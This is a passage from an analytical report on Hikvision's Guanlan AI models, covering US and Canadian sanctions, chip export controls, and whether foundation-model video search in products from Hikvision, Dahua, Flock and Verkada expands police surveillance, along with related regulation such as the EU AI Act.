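In March 2023, the Commerce Department added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries to the Entity List, which already included the parent company. Wang reported in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that the department also confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was a criterion for listing.

On 13 December 2024, Hikvision announced that contracts held through these subsidiaries had ended. Reuters (2024) reported that the contracts dated from 2017 and had a maintenance period of at least ten years. They are presumably the five projects that Prosper reviewed. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* suggested that the company expected more pressure from the incoming Trump administration.

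The exit is a real concession because the contracts still had years to run, but it cost Hikvision fairly little. IPVM estimated the five projects at $293 million spread over many years, which equals about 2% of Hikvision's revenue in 2025 alone. Ending a maintenance contract also leaves the cameras in place, and the police may still be using the equipment.

### Bans on buying and selling

The other main US restrictions rest largely on national security concerns that the Chinese state could use Hikvision equipment to spy on Americans or get into their networks. This charge is separate from the one that Hikvision cameras helped to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and proving either would not prove the other.

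The first of these measures was Section 889 of the defence budget law that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. It bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision video equipment and, since August 2020, from contracting with companies that use it. Hikvision told its partners that Congress had drafted the law quickly and without basing it on any evidence. Executive orders of November 2020 and June 2021 barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies on a US list, including Hikvision.

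The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had more effect on ordinary buyers. Most electronic devices need its authorisation to be sold in the United States. In March 2021, the FCC put Hikvision equipment on its Covered List, for equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and in November 2022 it adopted rules against authorising new equipment on the list. For Hikvision, the listing formally covers only certain uses, such as public safety, government buildings and critical infrastructure. The FCC could approve new cameras for other uses if it accepted a plan to keep them out of the prohibited ones, but it has not accepted one.

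Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules and mostly lost. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had ratified the contents of the list, so the companies could not contest their place on it, according to Justia's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024). But the court struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", and no plan has yet won approval because there is no new definition.

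Devices approved before the 2022 rules remained on sale. In October 2025, the FCC voted 3–0 to give itself a way to stop imports and sales of those devices, and to refuse approval to any device that contains parts from listed companies. Hikvision sued again in December, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, according to Reuters' *China's Hikvision Sues Challenging FCC Rules* (2025).

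In March 2026, the FCC proposed to use the new power. Chen (2026), the president of Hikvision USA, urged dealers to object and sent them a template. The FCC counted 22 comments that followed a single template (*Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment*, 2026). One dealer reported holding $500,000 of Hikvision stock, and another said the brand provided all of its revenue. The FCC decided that national security outweighed these losses and announced the ban on 26 June.

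For Hikvision, the ban applies only to imports and sales for the listed uses, and the FCC has suspended the part about critical infrastructure until it adopts a new definition of that term. A dealer can still sell an older approved model to a restaurant, for example. Owners can keep using cameras they have already bought.

*US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover* (Deng, 2026) reports that Hikvision called the decision politically motivated and said it lacked technical evidence and statutory authority. The complaint about technical evidence has some force, because the FCC relied mainly on a judgement that Congress had made in 2018. On statutory authority, Hikvision told the appeals court that Congress had given the FCC no power to pull authorised equipment off the market, according to *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says* (Dreid, 2026). The judges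 did not seem persuaded at the hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. There seems to be no ruling yet.

Pressure on the company grew through the rest of 2026. In August, the distributors Resideo and ADI agreed to stop selling Hikvision products in Nebraska in a settlement over allegations that they had marketed insecure cameras as safe, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (2026). The rule on components took effect on 13 October. The FCC first used it against two devices with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026). On 2 December, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying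 video surveillance cameras to the US market. The article describes the company as "not necessarily leaving" the American security market, so it may keep selling other products there.

On 27 June 2025, Canada went further than the United States by ordering Hikvision to close its Canadian subsidiary, which had operated since 2014. It also banned public bodies from buying or using the company's products. The government has kept its specific evidence secret, according to Daily Security Review's *Canada Orders Hikvision to Shut Down National Operations Over Security Concerns*. In a statement quoted by GDN Online, Hikvision said the order lacked a factual basis, fairness and transparency, and that the real reason was the parent company's country of origin. Outsiders cannot judge who is right while the evidence remains classified. There is no sign that Canada has withdrawn the order.

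### Whether the controls hinder Guanlan

Two sets of US export controls could affect Guanlan. The Entity List names Hikvision, while separate rules restrict exports of powerful AI chips to all of China. The US government tightened the chip rules four days before Hikvision's investor call in October 2023. When an investor asked about them on the call, Hikvision said its distilled models run on ordinary specialised chips, but conceded that the controls hurt Chinese AI as a whole.

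The answer is convincing for cameras. The 2023 rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, as do some compact chips with lower scores. Nvidia's A100, a common chip for training AI models, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip in the Guanlan camera shown in 2026 would score only 26 × 8 = 208, assuming its rating refers to 8-bit operations.

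But a distilled model needs a large model to imitate, and Hikvision has to get that model from somewhere. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, against two for running the finished model, and it involves trillions of tokens. Suppose the large model has 70 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training then requires

6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

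Training would take about ten months on a thousand A100s running at half their rated speed. Hikvision has not published its model size or token count, so the ones used here are invented, but the example shows why a company might need restricted chips for training even if its cameras do not.

Hikvision does not appear to have said which chips it trains Guanlan on. The closest evidence is a report by The China Project that the 2023 government contract for ethnic-minority analysis involved Nvidia chips. Hikvision's systems thus still included Nvidia hardware almost four years after the Entity List decision, which suggests that chips were getting past the export controls or that Hikvision or its suppliers had old stock. The chips in that contract were for running the analysis, so they do not show what Hikvision uses for training.

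Hikvision could also reduce its need for American chips by training on Chinese processors or renting computing time. Or it could start from a published model, for which another developer has already done most of the training. US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download.

The controls have not stopped Guanlan. The model in Hikvision's camera and the range of Guanlan products have both grown quickly. The controls may still have made training slower or more expensive, or kept the base models smaller than Hikvision wanted, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing the size of those models and the chips used to train them.

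The sales bans probably do more visible damage. Hikvision launched Guanlan abroad in 2025, more than two years after the FCC stopped authorising its new equipment, so a newly designed Guanlan camera could not legally go on sale in the United States. Hikvision did advertise AcuSeek to American customers in June 2025, presumably on recorders that the FCC had approved before the ban.

### Whether Guanlan is in use in Xinjiang

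No published source seems to report that Guanlan was used in Xinjiang. A direct link to the five police projects is also unlikely, because Hikvision won those contracts in or around 2017 and began large-scale pretraining only in 2021. It could have updated the systems before it left Xinjiang in 2024, but there is no evidence that it did. The 2023 contract for ethnic-minority analysis came a few months before Hikvision presented Guanlan to investors, and reports on the contract do not mention Guanlan.

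Before Guanlan, Hikvision advertised jobs in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, for people to label AI training data. The workers were to live and work in a camp of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. IPVM suggested that Hikvision might be developing AI that required knowledge of the Uyghur language. Hikvision replied that the jobs served commercial customers, not government projects, and it removed the advertisements to avoid confusion. It is unknown whether any data from that work was used in the Guanlan models.

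## Do foundation models change mass surveillance?

There is little evidence about Guanlan itself, so the most useful sources are the products on sale, search logs from American police forces and research on older AI in China. People disagree mainly about what used to limit surveillance. Critics think it was the need for human attention, which these models remove, while defenders think it was the law, which has not changed.

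### The two views

Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) makes the critics' case in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*. Nobody will pay officers to stand on every block and take notes on passers-by, because almost nothing happens in most places. A multimodal model could do the same job cheaply, and Stanley estimates that Google's Gemini can analyse video for about 10 cents an hour. It can also find things it has never seen. If it has learned from text that a zebra is like a striped horse, it may recognise one without having seen a photograph. The user only has to describe what to look for in a sentence. Stanley expects this kind of monitoring to eventually cover nearly every rule a camera can check.

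Critics are concerned about oversight as well as cost. A city council could read an older system's list of detectors, see roughly what the cameras were for, and vote on it. A system that can search for anything a user describes has no such list, so people walking past a camera today cannot know what someone will search the recording for next month.

Defenders reply that typed search adds no cameras or footage. Police with lawful access to a recording could always watch all of it. A search takes them to the relevant minutes, so they may see less of everyone else. Defenders also argue that the same query can find a lost child or a dissident, and that how it is used depends on the law and the customer. Many companies sell the technology, so they expect a boycott of Hikvision would mostly move sales to its competitors.

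Events in China lend this view some support. In 2022, people across the country protested against Covid-19 lockdowns. The authorities tracked down and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police before, according to *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The authorities used facial recognition, phone trackers and biometric databases, a year before Hikvision presented Guanlan.

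### The labour argument in numbers

A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day. If each person watches one stream, watching all of it takes

10,000 × 24 / 8 = 30,000 eight-hour shifts a day

A city with 10,000 cameras running all day produces 240,000 hours of video. Assigning one guard to each stream would take 30,000 eight-hour shifts a day, or a staff of 42,000 working five-day weeks. Guards often watch several streams at once, but even at 16 each the city would need 1,875 shifts a day, and people watching 16 screens miss a lot. At 10 cents per hour of video, a model could process everything for $24,000 a day, or just under $9 million a year, which many large cities could afford.

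People still have to check the results. Suppose 10,000 cameras each record 500 passers-by a day, or 5 million appearances in total, and an officer searches one day's footage for someone with a red jacket and a black backpack. If one person in 1,000 fits that description, and the system also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the rest, the officer gets about 10,000 results, half of them wrong. Nearly all the correct matches show other people who fit the description. At ten seconds per result, checking them all takes about 28 hours.

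Three and a half shifts is far less than 30,000, but it covers only one search. If the officer can narrow the search to 100 cameras and two hours, about eight results remain. The traffic and error rates are invented, but in general a vague description should work well only when the police already know roughly where and when to look.

Real error rates probably vary a lot between sites. Stanley quotes an IPVM test of one company's search product, in which some results were extremely impressive and others extremely bad. Models of this type also have trouble with counting and spatial relationships. A 2025 conference abstract on a Tsinghua University website, *基于大模型的公共安全监控文本到图像行人检索研究*, says that searching for pedestrians by text description is held back by models that work poorly outside the settings they were trained on. Its proposed method raised the share of queries with a correct first result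 by just over 4% on average.

Police also have to act on a match. ASPI cites a 2020 case in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, in which the police system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Software can find many more people than officers can arrest, but fines are easier to automate than arrests. A 2023 procurement document for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, called for AI that would detect illegal parking and street vending by itself and "intelligently enforce the law". It is unclear how much of this the town put into practice.

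### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

The best evidence on whether police replace staff with software predates foundation models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on local unrest in China with records of police purchases of facial-recognition systems and of the software their suppliers later developed. Police in places with unrest bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. Forces that bought more later hired fewer new staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

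Police buy these systems where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether the systems reduce unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect, so it is less likely that the result arose only because some cities were richer or more modern.

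The suppliers also benefited. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones, and was three times as likely to begin exporting. Even a small share of sales can shape what a company develops, which is relevant to Hikvision's argument that police now account for little of its revenue.

The study by Beraja and colleagues makes it difficult to argue that better tools merely save the police time, though they do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their results are for facial recognition, which identifies individuals. Typed search may have a weaker effect because it finds only people who fit a description.

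### How Hikvision compares with its rivals

Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival, launched a very similar family of models called Xinghan in September 2025. Dahua Technology's *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future* (2025) describes separate series for vision, language and multimodal tasks. WizSeek searches recordings by typed description, and another product raises alarms that users define in their own words. A crowd-analysis function can detect up to 5,000 people and corrects for umbrellas.

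The American company Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read number plates. Its *Flock FreeForm* describes a tool that lets users search for people and vehicles by typing a description, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". With permission, users can also search cameras belonging to other police forces, businesses and neighbouring properties. Verkada, another American company, also sells typed search, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search* describes its limits on queries.

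| Product | What users can search for | Published limits on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision AcuSeek | People and vehicles; almost any object on larger devices | Blocks discriminatory terms; no list published |
| Dahua WizSeek | People, vehicles, animals and items | None in the launch announcement |
| Flock FreeForm | People and vehicles, including on shared cameras | "Moderation tools", without details |
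| Verkada AI-Powered Search | People and objects, such as a worker's helmet | Bars race, ethnicity, nationality and subjective descriptions |

Other companies also offer typed search, but Hikvision's range of sensors and its record of police contracts in Xinjiang are more unusual. Hikvision says its larger recorders and servers can run AcuSeek on existing cameras that have no AI of their own, including those from other manufacturers. A customer could therefore make an old network searchable by replacing one recorder or server. Flock's network has a different advantage, because one query can search many organisations' cameras.

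### Whether typed search adds a new power

Some of this ability to search video by description is older than foundation models. Stanley notes that a 2019 ACLU report already covered searches such as one for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case. Hikvision's cheaper AcuSeek recorders find only people, vehicles and things associated with them, which is not a huge step beyond the older categories. The larger devices go further because they can detect objects without a fixed list of classes.

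Research on recognising people in images is older still. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri et al., 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, according to *Nature*'s press summary. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

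These figures count against the idea that surveillance is an accidental use of a neutral technology. But a patent doesn't show that a product was built, and the field grew enormously over those decades, which would raise the number of such papers even if their share stayed the same. "Data about humans" is also a broad category, which would presumably cover a system that stops a driverless car from hitting a pedestrian.

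Hikvision's own advertising weakens the claim that typed search only saves time. The company calls typed search the biggest leap in video security since the move from analogue to digital, and says it will fundamentally change investigations. Sellers exaggerate, but critics also consider typed search a major change.

The American logs suggest that police search for more minor behaviour when searching becomes easy. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Few officers would have spent hours going through recordings to find someone loitering. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a newer Flock tool lets police search for people by their movements, without a number plate, a name or even a crime.

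Typed search probably gives police a new power in practice, because hardly anyone carries out a search that would take a month of staff time, even if it is possible. Police logs from before and after adoption could test this. If typed search only saves time, forces should handle the same kinds of case and finish sooner. If it adds a power, the number of searches should rise and the typical offence should become less serious. Comparing forces that bought the system early with similar ones that bought it late would help rule out other causes.

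### Searches by ethnicity, religion or protest

Users can search by such traits on at least one American system. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used Flock's FreeForm search tool to look for people at least hundreds of times, and that some queries mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Not every query that mentions race is abusive, since a witness may well describe a suspect that way.

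The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found hundreds of number-plate searches between June 2024 and October 2025 that officers had logged with "roma" or a slur for Romani people, many without mentioning a suspected crime. Officers entered these terms as their reasons for searching, and the software did not look for ethnicity in the images. EFF also reported that police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 plate searches connected with protests. Both cases show what information some police want, regardless of the tool they use.

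Hikvision has sold the Chinese police software with categories of this kind. *Police in China can track protests by enabling ‘alarms’ on Hikvision software* (Bhuiyan, 2022) reported that technical documents for the company's Infovision IoT platform listed at least nine alarm types related to protest. The documents also included data fields for religion, ethnicity and political status. Hikvision's website listed alarms for "religion" and for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, until IPVM asked about them. An officer could trigger an alarm by reporting an event, so the list does not prove that cameras recognised protests automatically. A multimodal model that responds to written instructions could provide that automatic recognition.

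AcuSeek's filter is meant to block abusive uses of biometric data as well as discriminatory terms. Hikvision does not publish the blocked terms or say how the filter works, and there seems to be no independent test of it. Hikvision's *What makes AcuSeek AI-enabled text search on Hik-Connect 6 smart and secure?*, an article about typed search in its mobile app, covers encryption and data storage but does not mention a filter. The white paper is in French, so it describes an export product. Recorders sold to Chinese police may have different rules.

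Even a working filter could reject the word "Uyghur" and still accept "man in an embroidered square cap", which describes the *doppa* that many Uyghur men wear. "Woman in a headscarf" and "person holding a placard" are ordinary descriptions with innocent uses, and a picture query has no words to block. The image encoder probably learned what these things look like from its internet training data, and filtering queries does not remove that knowledge.

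A tester could largely resolve the matter in a few days by running a few hundred queries with ethnic terms, religious garments and protest signs, in several languages and as pictures, on both an export recorder and a Chinese one. The tester should publish which queries got through and how accurate the results were. A search for an ethnic group is dangerous even when it returns the wrong people, because the police may act on it.

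### Whether rules on use can hold

Audit logs are the main safeguard that vendors offer. Hikvision says it protects the timestamps in AcuSeek's log with the hash function SHA-256, which turns a record into a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. Only someone with a trustworthy copy of the original code can detect tampering this way. If the police own the recorder and nobody else sees the log, only the police can audit their use of the system.

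In the United States, surveillance rules often fail even where outsiders can check compliance. Recommendations on surveillance technology published by the City of Berkeley (2026) describe another Californian city where 29 of 30 licence-plate cameras had a statewide search setting switched on without the city's knowledge. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut down all the cameras in February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract with Flock.

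Flock has since tightened its rules. Users must now give a proper reason for a search, whereas before they could type anything into an open text field, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). Flock has also promised local police more control over what other forces may search for. Chad Marlow of the ACLU objects that the company has repeatedly failed to enforce such limits. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, argues in Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) that judges issuing warrants, not police officers, should decide whom to search for.

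These cases offer support to both sides. The rules failed, sometimes for more than a year, but audits and journalists exposed the failures, and elected councillors could cancel a contract. Defenders of the technology are right that institutions matter a great deal, which is why their argument is weak for China.

ASPI based its report on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and its own tests of Chinese language models. It found that the Communist Party directly controls the police, prosecutors and courts, which leaves almost no room for independent review. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. In Shanghai, defence lawyers get no information about the algorithms and data behind an AI system that helps process criminal cases.

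The same report is more cautious about the technology. ASPI judged that generative AI in city surveillance networks was still at a fairly early stage, although many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ASPI expected the main benefit to come from combining large amounts of data and directing officials quickly. On that view, a model that searches video is only one part of the change, and perhaps not the largest.

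An independent auditor could measure how much written limits achieve by checking the reasons officers logged, before and after Flock's new rules, against their case files. In China, convincing evidence that limits work would be a court that threw out an improper search, or a police force that punished officers for one and published the details, but ASPI's account gives little reason to expect either.

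### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on these uses, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, religion, political opinions or certain other traits. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data and some police work. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the building of face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

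Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

Most typed searches probably fall outside these bans. Clothing such as a red jacket or a headscarf is not biometric data, although a search for headscarves would mostly find Muslim women. A search by skin colour comes closer to the kind of sorting the bans prohibit. AcuSearch, a companion to AcuSeek that follows one person across cameras, may raise further questions if it relies more on face or body shape than on clothes.

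The Act classes many permitted biometric systems as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Police who use facial recognition on recordings to find a suspect generally need authorisation. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal left the existing bans in force.

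A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Hikvision, 7% of 2025 revenue would be about $900 million. The Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, so it does not restrict what Hikvision supplies to police in China.
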